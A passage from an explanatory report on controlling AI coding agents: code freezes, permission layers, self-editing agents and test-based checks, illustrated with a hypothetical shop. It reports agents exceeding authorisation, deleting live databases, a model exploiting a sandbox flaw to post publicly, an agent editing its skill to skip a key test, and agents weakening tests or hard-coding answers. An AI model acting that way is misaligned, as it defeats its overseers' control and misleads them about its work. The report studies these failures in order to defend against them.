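These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary work, because no run could succeed within the rules. The agents may also have taken the repeated reminders as permission to ignore the obstacle. But a freeze regularly makes a task impossible to complete within the rules, and impatient users give similar reminders.

The user's behavior also affected how often agents broke the rule. With the reminders on, three open-weight models broke it in 65.3% of runs when a simulated user kept telling them to "just handle it", and in 41.7% when the user kept asking for reasons. Telling the agent to keep notes on the basis for each decision lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, even with no user present.

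**The agent reads the freeze narrowly.** If the shop announces a "code freeze", an agent could reasonably conclude that it may still change a tax rate in the live settings, since that involves no code. Falk would understand that the shop wants two weeks without changes. The shop can reduce this problem by listing databases, settings and cloud resources in the announcement, but it will probably forget something.

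**The instruction never reaches a second agent.** Falk tells her agent about the freeze, but it gives part of the work to another agent with a short description that leaves out the freeze. Or an automation she set up in June starts at 2 a.m. on 23 December, and its prompt doesn't mention the freeze because nobody has edited it since.

### One breach is enough

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports how often agents exceed their authority more generally, based on 6,864 runs with 24 combinations of models, settings and agent software. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), the 286 tasks came from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, so they are harder than a typical day's work. Agents overstepped more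 often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted instructions, and less often if they asked the user first.

*CCTU* (2026) found even higher rates: every model broke a stated constraint in more than half of instances. Many of those constraints limited how often a model could use a tool, and breaking such a limit matters much less than breaking a freeze.

An agent could do far better than any of these results and still be likely to break a freeze. Suppose that the chance of a breach is only 1 in 10,000 for each action. If ten agents each take about thirty actions a day, they take about 5,000 during a freeze from 20 December to 5 January. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

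1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

| Chance of a breach per action | Over 500 actions | Over 5,000 actions | Over 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A model that is ten times more reliable will therefore break the freeze about as many times as before if the shop uses it for ten times as many actions. Falk might touch the live system only five times during the whole freeze, so a rule that she follows imperfectly can still hold.

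Real breaches aren't independent, because an agent that loses track of the rule in the morning may break it all afternoon. At the same average breach rate, this clustering makes a freeze more likely to pass without any breach, but a freeze that fails may involve many breaches.

### Enforcing a freeze by permission

Meta began enforcing its code freezes through permissions early on. During the strictest freezes, its tools blocked every change unless someone obtained an exception. A company can block changes in several places.

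| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked branches | Merging changes into the shared code | Releasing code merged earlier, and direct changes to live systems |
| A deployment pipeline that refuses | New releases through the normal route | Commands sent straight to a database or cloud provider |
| Withdrawn or read-only credentials | Changes made with those credentials | Other credentials that the agent can find |
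| Separate production accounts | Development agents reaching live systems | Agents that need production access for their work |
| Time-limited emergency access | Standing exceptions to the freeze | Mistakes while the access lasts |

Suppose the shop only locks its main branch. On 23 December, an agent investigating a slow sales report finds duplicate customer records in the live database and deletes them with one command. The lock doesn't stop it, because the command involves no commit, pull request or deployment. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS were of the same kind.

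The pipeline needs its own check for the freeze, which GitLab's older instructions left each project to add. The shop should also pause releases already scheduled when the freeze starts, and extend the freeze to the tools that change live settings.

Credentials need the most care, because agents can use ones that nobody meant them to have. Giving an agent a read-only database account achieves little if it can open a file containing a more powerful token. The organization has to find and revoke such tokens. An agent that runs under an engineer's role also has that engineer's access, as happened in Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption.

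Keeping production in a separate account makes this easier, because development tokens won't work there. Backups belong in a third account, where neither the agent nor anyone using its usual credentials can delete them.

The shop still needs a way to make urgent repairs. If the checkout fails on Christmas Eve, Brandt could approve a credential that lets Falk's agent change one payment table and expires automatically after an hour. He should see the commands first, because a mistake that takes nine seconds can still happen within that hour. The agent must not be able to issue the credential or lift the freeze, so the freeze can't be kept in settings the agent can edit. Approval also has to be quick, or someone will keep a permanent credential for emergencies.

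Permissions can fail too. Lee and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, while the benchmark's instructions were to open a public pull request. The sandbox blocked access to the public site, but the model found a vulnerability in it and opened the pull request. So it is still worth telling agents about the freeze, and telling them to stop and report when the system blocks them. The shop can also test the freeze on its first day by having the agent's account try to write to an empty table in the live database. If the write succeeds, the freeze depends on the agent following instructions.

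### Meta's alternative to freezing everything

A blanket freeze stops harmless changes along with dangerous ones. Meta has tried to block only the dangerous ones with Diff Risk Score, the risk model it also uses to assign extra reviewers. Meta (2025) says it has eliminated major code freezes, and that during one event in 2024 engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.

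Before models were used, experts listed the parts of the code they thought were risky. Mockus and colleagues checked this method against past changes and found that it would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. A model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same number.

Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, an early version held back 26% of changes, and Meta had no major outages. In the winter freeze that followed, a later version held back 16%. Engineers made 42% more changes than in the previous winter, yet outages fell by 52%. The drop is impressive, but this wasn't a controlled trial, and other things at Meta may have changed between the two winters.

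*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares a version based on a language model with the simpler statistical model then in use. The test data contained about 181,000 changes and 305 outages, enough to estimate how many changes Meta would hold back for each outage it caught.

| Share of changes held back | Outages caught, older model | Outages caught, language model | Changes held back per outage caught, language model |
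|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% | About 110 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | About 140 |
| Riskiest 50% (peak periods) | 84.6% | 88.5% | About 340 |

Even at the strictest setting, the model misses more than a tenth of outages, and nearly all the changes it holds back are harmless. Meta can tolerate the needless holds because the author of a harmless change can wait a few days or explain why it should go out sooner.

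The system relies most on a human author when it lets a flagged change go ahead because the developer gave an accepted reason. In July 2023, a third of the changes that the model flagged went ahead this way. An engineer who writes "urgent fix" knows that a manager may ask about it later. An agent can supply a suitable reason for every change it makes, so the company would need a person to give the reason or approve it.

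The risk scores also depend on the author, though less than one might expect. The older model used the number of changes the author had made before and whether she had created the file. In the model that Mockus and colleagues fitted, measures of the author's expertise added little, and the file's history of outages mattered far more. A longer test plan significantly lowered the predicted risk, but a long test plan from an agent is no evidence of careful thought. The language model version also takes the test plan as input, and it was trained on changes from 2022 and 2023, nearly all of them written by people.

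*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sorts changes by whether a person or a bot wrote them. Changes made by prepared prompts for narrow jobs, such as removing unused code, can be merged without human review if the prompt has gone 60 days without causing an outage, has had few changes reversed or rejected, and has completed enough changes to judge it by. Meta also caps how many changes each prompt can make per day. The system relies on a prompt's record at one kind of job instead of trust in an author, and a general-purpose agent can't be judged in the same way.

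Changes that went through Meta's system caused outages at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but Meta had selected them for being safe. Meta still has code freezes, and the system won't automatically clear a human-written change that falls under one.

Another approach is to assess each change without considering its author. Amazon's Prime Video blocks all changes during live events, and *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a model there that uses only the change itself. On past data, 92.6% of the changes the model flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8% of the risky changes. The 92.6% would probably be much lower where dangerous changes are as rare as they are at Meta. As of July 2026, Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

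All these models score code changes, so none of them would have examined the command that deleted Lemkin's database. Meta says changes to settings are another large cause of its outages, but its models for those are at an earlier stage. The shop couldn't build even the code model, because Meta trained its own on 1,981 changes that had caused outages, and the shop wouldn't have nearly that many. A small company would do better to use permissions to block every change except the few that can't wait, and have a person approve those.

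## Who can review a change when an agent edits its own instructions?

A permission that blocks changes works only if the agent can't edit it. An agent may be able to edit several things about itself, including its permission settings. Teams usually allow some self-edits because they are useful. For example, an agent that writes down what it learned from a failure may avoid repeating it.

Suppose the shop's agent also handles deployments. Before each one, it runs an integration test to confirm that the checkout, the payment code and the warehouse system still work together. The test usually takes forty minutes. One evening it is still running when the change window closes, so the deployment fails. The agent then adds "skip the slow integration test" to its deployment skill. The next deployment takes ten minutes and succeeds.

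That line may have removed the shop's most useful check. The test may have been slow that evening because the warehouse connection kept hanging, which is the kind of fault the test is meant to catch.

### What an agent can edit about itself

Whether anyone reviews a self-edit depends mostly on where the software keeps the edited text.

| What the agent edits | What it contains | Does the edit normally pass through a repository and review? |
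|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes the agent keeps between sessions | Usually not, because the agent writes them directly |
| Skills | Instructions and scripts for one kind of task | Yes if the team keeps them in its repository; no if they are in a personal folder or the vendor's storage |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | Standing rules for all work in a repository | Usually, but the edit can take effect before anyone approves it |
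| Tool list | Programs and outside services the agent can use | Sometimes; a shared list may be in the repository, but a tool that the agent installs mid-session isn't |
| Permission settings | What the agent may do, and what it must ask about | Sometimes; a team may review shared settings but rarely sees personal ones |

An agent reads instruction files from the copy it is working on. If it edits AGENTS.md on its own branch, the new rule can apply to the rest of its work there before anyone merges the change.

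The line about the integration test would have much the same effect in memory, in a skill or in an instruction file. If the shop requires approval for skills but lets the agent write to its memory freely, the line can still reach later sessions through memory. The agent may bypass review without intending to, just by recording the lesson as a note.

### The author is also the subject

When Joel Brandt reviews an ordinary change, his decision doesn't alter the proposer. A self-edit alters the judgement the agent will use to propose and explain later changes, and to answer anyone who asks whether the self-edit was a good idea. This weakens attribution, separation of duties and review in different ways.

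Changes are harder to attribute because the agent's account name stays the same when its instructions change. The log lists May's and June's deployments under the same agent, although it ran the integration test in May and skipped it in June. If an investigator asks the agent why it skipped the test, it will answer with the edited skill in its context, and may well describe skipping the test as the shop's normal procedure.

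The edit weakens separation of duties because only the agent agreed to the new testing policy. Ines Falk had asked only for a deployment. Brandt may keep approving each release, assuming that the test still runs. If the shop deploys five times a day, one unreviewed line affects a hundred deployments in twenty working days. An AI reviewer may not help, since it can make the same mistakes as the agent, and here it may also read the same edited file.

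Even if Brandt does review the line, he can't see what it will do. He can run a changed program, but the effect of an instruction depends on how a model interprets it. The agent might skip only that test, or it might start skipping other tests because they are slow. The edit also hides any problems the test would have caught, and the deployment record looks better because a test that doesn't run can't fail.

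### Could such an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA's exemption for trusted robots requires that no single party can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A self-editing agent might meet this condition if "codebase" covers only the program and the model, and not the skills that the program reads as text, but that reading would defeat the condition's purpose. The line about the integration test changed the agent's behaviour just as a line of code would have.

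*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a theoretical paper on agents that change after a user has given them permission to act. It offers a better definition of the authorised party, as the model plus the instructions, memory, tools and skills around it. By that definition, an agent that writes its own skills changes its own codebase without anyone else's agreement.

Outsiders can also influence an agent's instructions. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, a user authorises a coding agent to diagnose a failing test, and the agent later stores untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, so whoever wrote that output has changed the agent's instructions.

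The shop could try to meet the condition by requiring two people to approve every self-edit, as SLSA's Level 4 already requires for ordinary code. With only one approver, Falk could approve an edit she had asked for. A self-editing agent could plausibly meet the condition if two people also had to approve every change to its memory, so an agent that writes its memory directly can't.

Strangers can also trigger proposals from Dependabot, which SLSA accepts, because a library's maintainers decide when to release a new version. But a release only gives Dependabot another version number to propose, without changing the rules that determine what it proposes.

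### Permission that outlives the agent it was meant for

Access raises a similar problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how agents get permission to act, describes self-modifying agents as a moving target. A company grants access to an agent with certain instructions and tools, but the agent may have different ones by its next action. For example, if a coding agent installs a package, it can then do anything the package can do.

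Surapani and colleagues suggest tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, a short code computed from the instructions, model, tool list and memory. When any of these changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the credentials stop working until someone authorises the agent again. But an ordinary fingerprint also changes when the agent corrects a spelling mistake in its notes. They acknowledge that natural-language text would have to be fingerprinted "meaningfully", but don't explain how.

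Zhang and Zhang split the problem in two. Each grant of permission fixes a ceiling, which is everything the agent may ever do under that grant, and a list of the kinds of self-edit that the grant survives. The permissions in force are

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means that only what appears in both sets counts. If the ceiling covers editing code, running tests and deploying to a test system, and the agent proposes to deploy to the live system as well, the intersection leaves that out. A good record can persuade the system to activate more of what lies below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise it. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent stays below the ceiling if every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter, and if the monitor never underestimates what an action will do.

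The list of tolerated self-edits could have kept the agent from skipping the integration test. If edits to the deployment skill aren't on the list, the grant lapses as soon as the agent makes one, even though every action it then proposes is below the ceiling. The ceiling would not have stopped this, because the agent already had the permissions it needed to skip a test.

Agents that copy themselves need even more record-keeping. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) considers an agent that creates a modified successor, keeps several successful versions running, merges their changes and later goes back to an older version. Each version may pass its own checks while the shop loses track of how much access they have in total. If the shop withdrew a permission after March and then restores the March version, it also has to make sure the permission stays withdrawn.

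An agent that can change its own permission settings is unsafe, because it can remove any limit they impose. An organization should therefore keep those settings, and the program that enforces them, where the agent can't change them, and require two people to approve any change. This sacrifices very little, because an agent can learn to do its work better without deciding what it's allowed to do.

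### Why restoring the old file may not restore the old agent

If Brandt finds the line about the integration test, he can delete it in a minute. But by then the agent may have saved other notes while that line was in effect, such as "deployments take ten minutes" or "Falk prefers fast releases".

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a framework for this problem. It divides an agent into five layers that differ in how easily people can see a change and undo it. Tallam combines these properties into a rough score for how hard each layer is to govern:

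score = how often it changes × how strongly it affects behaviour × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 only prevents division by something close to zero.

| Layer | Visibility | Reversibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Later training for safety and manners | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as a role or character file | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
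| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Changes to the model's weights while in use | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact scores mean little. The contrast between the agent's self-description and its memory is more useful. The self-description can change constantly, but it is easy to read and restore. People can read the memory too, but they can't easily tell how much each note will affect a later decision. Tallam calls the result a ratchet. The longer a bad instruction stays in place, the more it shapes the memory, and the less it helps to remove the instruction.

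Tallam tested this on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description told the model to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. While the edited version was in place, the model built up a memory from conversations in which users asked for speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model scored how strongly the answers to five workplace dilemmas showed the decisive style. One dilemma was whether to release a hotfix after only a brief test.

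The score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 under the edited one with memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is good evidence that restoring one file can leave much of an agent's changed behaviour in place, but weaker evidence for the ratchet. The remembered conversations contained direct requests, such as to put speed and momentum ahead of completeness, and these would probably have pushed the model the same way even if nobody had edited its description. Tallam did not run a comparison in which the model built up the same memory under the original file.

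A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten tasks and measured how far the meaning of each answer moved from the original, without using a model as judge. By that measure, 78% and 80% of the shift remained after the restoration. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written beforehand, none of which concerned the tasks. For GPT-4o mini, the answers after the restoration were about as far from the original as those under the edited description with no memory (0.149 and 0.153). Tallam acknowledges that adding any text to a model's context might have this effect and plans a larger study to separate the explanations.

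The shop can take the simplest precaution without waiting for that study, by saving dated copies of the memory along with the skills. Brandt can then restore both to the evening before the failed deployment. He will lose anything useful the agent has learned since, which is one more reason to catch a bad self-edit early. Tallam also recommends separating "authorization to act from authorization to become". In the shop, permission to deploy would then not include permission to rewrite the deployment procedure.

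### Do self-edits fix the failure that prompted them?

An agent usually gives a reason for editing its own instructions. For example, it may explain that a deployment failed because a test was slow, and that skipping the test will prevent the same failure. Brandt might reasonably assume that the edit at least addresses that failure.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) checks whether agents' edits respond to the failures that prompt them. It uses public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the log of the failure and proposes an improvement, a coding agent implements it, and the system tests the new version on a benchmark. Because the choice is random, an edit that responds to the failure should fix that task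 more often than the agent's other failed tasks.

Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. The repair rate for other failures was 11.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 58 tasks in the main run on one benchmark, a typical edit repaired about seven and broke about six.

The scores in that run still rose from generation to generation. Rong He simulated the run with edits that were as likely to harm as to help, and kept the system's own rules for choosing which versions to build on. The best simulated agent typically solved 51% of the tasks, and the best real one solved 50%. Selection could therefore explain the improvement even if the agents had no insight into their failures, though the simulation doesn't prove that it does. If it does, a company that copies the self-editing but not the testing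 may get changes no better than random ones.

These results may not carry over to the shop's agent. The reasoning model had to propose general improvements, and the coding agent that implemented them was never shown the failure. Both models are also old by current standards. So Rong He ran further experiments that gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a question it had got wrong and the correct answer, then had it rewrite its own instructions. This time the edits were directed, and they repaired the question shown 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other failed questions.

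But the edits also lowered accuracy on the full set of questions by 19 percentage points on average, because the edited versions got 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. In more than half of those cases, the problem was the answer's form. Many edits had rewritten a line that kept the reasoning short and set the format of the final answer. In a second study, the model could not edit that line, and its edits made only 5% to 7% of correct answers wrong. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the comparison supports locking the parts of an agent's instructions that everything else depends on. The second study also confirmed that relevant feedback helped Qwen3-4B repair the failure it was shown. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the result was inconclusive.

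The model's explanations of its failures were often wrong. In one experiment, its instructions contained a bad rule, to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". Rong He examined 12 edits that followed such failures. In six, the model attributed the error to not following the rule, when following it had caused the error. None of the edits fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake if it blames the test for a delay that began at the warehouse.

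### Letting the agent propose and a person confirm

One way to control self-edits is to take away the agent's ability to write them. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for companies that trade abroad, which learns from its conversations with each user. It can change only a profile of the user, a long-term memory and a set of skills, and never changes its model, its tools or how it learns.

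EvoAgent's agents can read skills and propose changes to them, but have no command for writing one. A proposal can create a skill, replace one or alter an exact passage. The server checks the proposal, stores it, and shows the user every file the proposal would write. If the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy, so the agent can't show one text and save another. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed it. It also keeps one previous version for undoing a mistake, but after two bad edits in a row, that version contains the first bad edit.

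EvoAgent's first open-source release enforced confirmation only in the user interface. The current release enforces it on the server, so confirmation is now required rather than just expected. Zhang and colleagues report that 55 automated tests of the mechanism pass, but they haven't measured whether confirmation leads to better skills.

EvoAgent controls memory less strictly than skills. The agent can write to memory directly, either at the user's request or when it reviews a finished session. A user who confirms skills carefully may therefore never see a lesson that the agent saved as a memory. Skills should be controlled more strictly, because loading one can also switch on the tools it names. But the distinction hardly matters for the integration test, because the same five words work in either a skill or a memory.

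The user who was working with the agent also confirms the change. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, where a bad skill mostly harms its owner. In the shop, under the same arrangement, Falk would approve changes to an agent that deploys everyone's code.

### Letting the agent write the rule and a test decide

A second design leaves people out of individual decisions. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built software that surrounds an agent and monitors its scores as it works. When the scores stall or drop and a closer check confirms that something failed, the software saves the session and notifies the agent. The agent investigates the failure and writes a rule to prevent it. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, determines whether the rule stays.

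Where possible, that program replays stored sessions with the new rule in place. It uses up to three sessions that contain the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent did at least one thing well. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule stays if it passes both parts of a test:

- In at least one failed session, the score that the rule was meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more.
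- No score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

The second condition takes priority, so a large improvement can't make up for harm elsewhere.

Replay rejected 383 rules across 16 runs with four models. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but harmed something that used to work. The other 172 hadn't fixed the failure. A company that checked only whether each rule fixed the original failure would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, since two protected cases can reveal only some of the side effects.

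When the software can't replay a session, it monitors the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. If there is no earlier record, the software assumes the failure used to happen every time, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. This test has no protected cases. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, where replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment, the software rejected no rules.

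Agents using the harness completed slightly more of their work in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't compare the harness with an agent that keeps all its rules without testing them first, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from testing. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the test. They measured only how well the agent did its tasks, so a rule that made it faster but less safe could pass.

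Rules that work individually can still do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over an unmodified version shrank steadily and then became a deficit while its active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though each rule had passed its own test. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. The software also replays all the stored failures with every active rule in place, but that check is designed to detect a clear drop in a single session, and this decline was small and spread over many sessions.

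### Who would notice the skipped test?

| Design | Who or what could catch the line | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its memory directly | Nobody, until a bad release | Nobody has to read the memory |
| Skill kept in the repository, with required approval | Brandt | He skims one line in a long pull request |
| EvoAgent's confirmation | Falk | She is keen to get releases out, or the agent saves the line as a memory |
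| Self-Healing Harness, with replay | The replay test | No replayed session includes a defect that the integration test caught |
| Self-Healing Harness, without replay | Nobody | The next three deployments finish on time |
| Credentials tied to a fingerprint | Whoever has to authorise the agent again | That person renews access without reading the edit |
| Ceiling and list of tolerated self-edits | The monitor, if the list excludes deployment skills | The list allows edits to skills |

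Replay looks like the best automatic defence, but the odds are poor. Suppose the shop has 40 stored sessions that could serve as protected cases, and the integration test caught a real defect in two of them. If the software picks two sessions at random, the chance that it picks at least one of those is

1 − (38/40 × 37/39) ≈ 10%

The real chance may be even lower. The harness stores only sessions in which the agent's work went wrong, so it may never have stored a deployment where the test found a defect and the agent responded correctly. Replaying a deployment also requires rebuilding the shop's systems as they were that day, so the software might have to watch the next three deployments instead. All three would finish in ten minutes, so the rule would stay.

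The harness also has to activate a rule to test it. That is harmless on a benchmark, but here the agent could release untested code to customers during the test. For a deployment skill, the shop should run the test on a copy of its systems.

Brandt has the best chance of understanding the line, because he may remember why the shop wrote the test. But he needs to see it by itself, not among thirty edits in a pull request about something else. The shop can require a separate pull request for any edit to a skill or instruction file. It can also have the agent load only the merged version, so that an edit on the agent's own branch doesn't take effect before it is merged.

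Falk is in a worse position, even if EvoAgent shows her the same words, because her deployment has just failed and the agent is offering to prevent another failure. A fingerprint would alert someone to the edit wherever the agent had saved it, including in memory, but that person would still have to read it and recognise the danger.

### What approval costs

Having a person approve every self-edit would take a lot of time. In the 16 runs by Tayebati and colleagues, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, or about 144 per run and roughly one for every two or three attempts at a task. If Brandt spent three minutes on each rule, a single run would take him more than seven hours. Surapani and colleagues, like Amazon's Eric Brandwine, also warn that people who get too many requests start approving them mechanically.

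Automatic testing with the harness also cost 72% more than running the agent alone, and took between 1.7 and about 7 times as long. But it could reduce Brandt's load, because it rejected 46% of the proposed rules. If he reviewed only the rest, he would have about 78 per run, which would take just under four hours.

The benefit of learning fast seems modest so far. The harness raised the task-completion score by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points, excluding the command-line benchmark, which had only ten tasks. If the shop's agent gained about as much, waiting a few days for approval would delay only a small improvement, while one bad line in a deployment skill could cause an outage. Waiting could matter more for an agent that keeps improving over months of work, but these runs were too short to show whether an agent would.

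The shop can review lessons differently depending on what they change. If the agent learns that the warehouse system restarts at 3 a.m., it can save that at once, since a mistake would probably only cause a failed attempt. A lesson that removes a check, skips an approval or adds a tool should wait for review by a person who didn't direct the work. The agent shouldn't classify its own lessons, because it could save "skip the slow integration test" without review as a fact about slow tests.

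A simple way to avoid that decision is to divide the work between two agents. One develops and tests changes and keeps a memory, with no limit on how fast it learns. The other deploys the changes, has no memory, and starts each time from skills that two people have approved. If the first agent finds a better way to deploy, it opens a pull request against the second agent's skill. Brandt might get a few of these requests a week, so he would have time to ask what each test is for before agreeing to skip it.

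## Can tests, gradual rollout and rollback replace an accountable author?

Joel Brandt wants to keep the slow integration test because it judges a release by how the software behaves. It works equally well whether Ines Falk, an agent or a stranger wrote the code. Some teams have concluded that, with enough controls like this one, they don't need an accountable author or a human reviewer. Their argument has three premises:

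1. What matters about a change is how the software behaves afterwards, and tests can judge most of that.
2. If the tests miss a fault, a release to a few customers will reveal it before it does much harm.
3. The team can then undo the change and its effects.

If all three premises are true, it hardly matters who wrote a change or whether anyone understood it. A careless author would cause some failed releases but no outages. However, each premise is true of only some changes.

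### Controls that ignore the author

Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the code that lists search results. Automated tests run the new code, compare its output with the expected results, and block the merge if they differ. The new version then goes to 1% of customers while everyone else stays on the old one. Monitoring software compares error rates, response times and completed orders in the two groups. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the software returns that 1% to the old version without paging anyone. Otherwise it extends the release to 10% of customers, then half, then all.

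The shop can also limit how fast one actor can make changes, for example by letting an agent alter no more than 50 prices an hour. This reduces the harm from faults that nobody has noticed yet. But if the limit applies to each account, ten agents with separate accounts can alter 500 prices an hour, so the shop should limit the total number of changes to the price list instead.

DORA's 2025 survey gives the argument some support. According to Google Cloud, teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems gained from AI, while teams with slow processes and tightly connected systems saw little or no benefit. Google Cloud attributes unstable releases to controls too weak to handle more changes. That explanation is an interpretation of survey answers, but it is what we would expect if the argument were right.

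### When the agent also writes the tests

Tests can only catch errors in code they run. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) cites a study of 4,882 agent pull requests in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java and only 27% in Python. The rest need new tests, which the agent usually writes. If someone asks for a discount on orders over $50 and the agent also gives it to orders of exactly $50, its test will probably expect the same wrong discount.

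An agent can also alter a test that blocks its change. Milanese and colleagues cite reports of agents that deleted failing tests or edited the expected values instead of fixing the code. Their study compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, all from the same 391 Java projects. Among changes of the same size in the same project, those involving agents were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them. When they did modify a test, they more often added an assertion, a line that compares a result with its expected value. This is mildly reassuring, but a rewritten assertion also counts as an added one, and it may check less than the original.

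Removing all of a test's assertions is the most obvious way to weaken it, because the test then fails only if the code crashes. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agents' pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in other pull requests. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of these, agents removed all assertions far more often than people did. Some cases may have been harmless reorganisations. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

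Agents may also leave outdated tests unchanged. In a benchmark that Milanese and colleagues cite, three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. The agents were responding to failures, and these tests didn't fail.

A test can also pass because it replaces part of the system with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference within the same Java projects, so the gap may come from which projects use agents. A mock bank that always answers within a second would not expose the pile-up at the shop's checkout, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

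*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a passed test suite can be. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, and the gap grew with program size. In the worst case among programs over 25,000 lines, the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

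Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together gets the same score. No tested model closed the gap entirely, but stronger models had smaller gaps, so the best current models may do better than those tested.

The shop can keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them, and require a person's approval for any edit to an existing test. It can also check the tests themselves with mutation testing, which *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) recommends among other checks. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code and runs the tests again. If it changes "over $50" to "over $500" and every test still passes, no test checks where the discount starts. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the mistake at exactly $50, though, because the test expects the same wrong result that the code produces.

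For that, the shop needs a statement of what it wants that doesn't come from the agent. In an interview with SE Radio (2026), Amazon's Marc Brooker recommends writing an explicit specification and using it to guide both the code and property-based tests. A property-based test checks a general rule, such as "no order of $50 or less gets this discount", against many generated orders. Falk would have to write, or at least read, that rule.

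### Faults that a small release misses

Suppose the small release handles 10,000 requests an hour, which is 1% of the shop's traffic. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests appears about ten times an hour, so the monitoring software should detect it quickly. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000,000 appears about once every four days, and by then the shop has probably released the change to everyone.

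| Fault affects | Appears in the small release | Wait for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Times a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | Ten times an hour | 18 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Once an hour | 3 hours | 2,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Once in 10 hours | 30 hours | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in about four days | 12½ days | 24 |

Twenty-four failures a day matter a great deal if each one charges a customer twice, but may not matter if customers only have to reload a page.

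The table is also optimistic because the software has to tell the new fault apart from ordinary errors. If 1 request in 1,000 fails anyway, the small release produces about 240 errors a day, with chance variation of about 15 either way. A new fault in 1 of 10,000 requests adds 24, which looks like a day with slightly more ordinary errors than usual.

Waiting longer doesn't help much when agents make many changes. If they make 20 a day and each stays in partial release for 12½ days, 250 will be in partial release at once. When errors rise, the shop will struggle to work out which change caused them.

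Some faults appear only under certain conditions, so a release to a small share of customers can miss them even if it runs for a long time. The thirty-second wait at the checkout did no harm from May until November, when a bank stopped responding on a busy evening. Even if the bank had failed during the small release, 1% of customers might have been too few to cause a backlog. Other faults don't produce errors at all. If an agent applies the wrong tax rate, the checkout still works and completed orders may even rise.

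### Harm that rollback leaves behind

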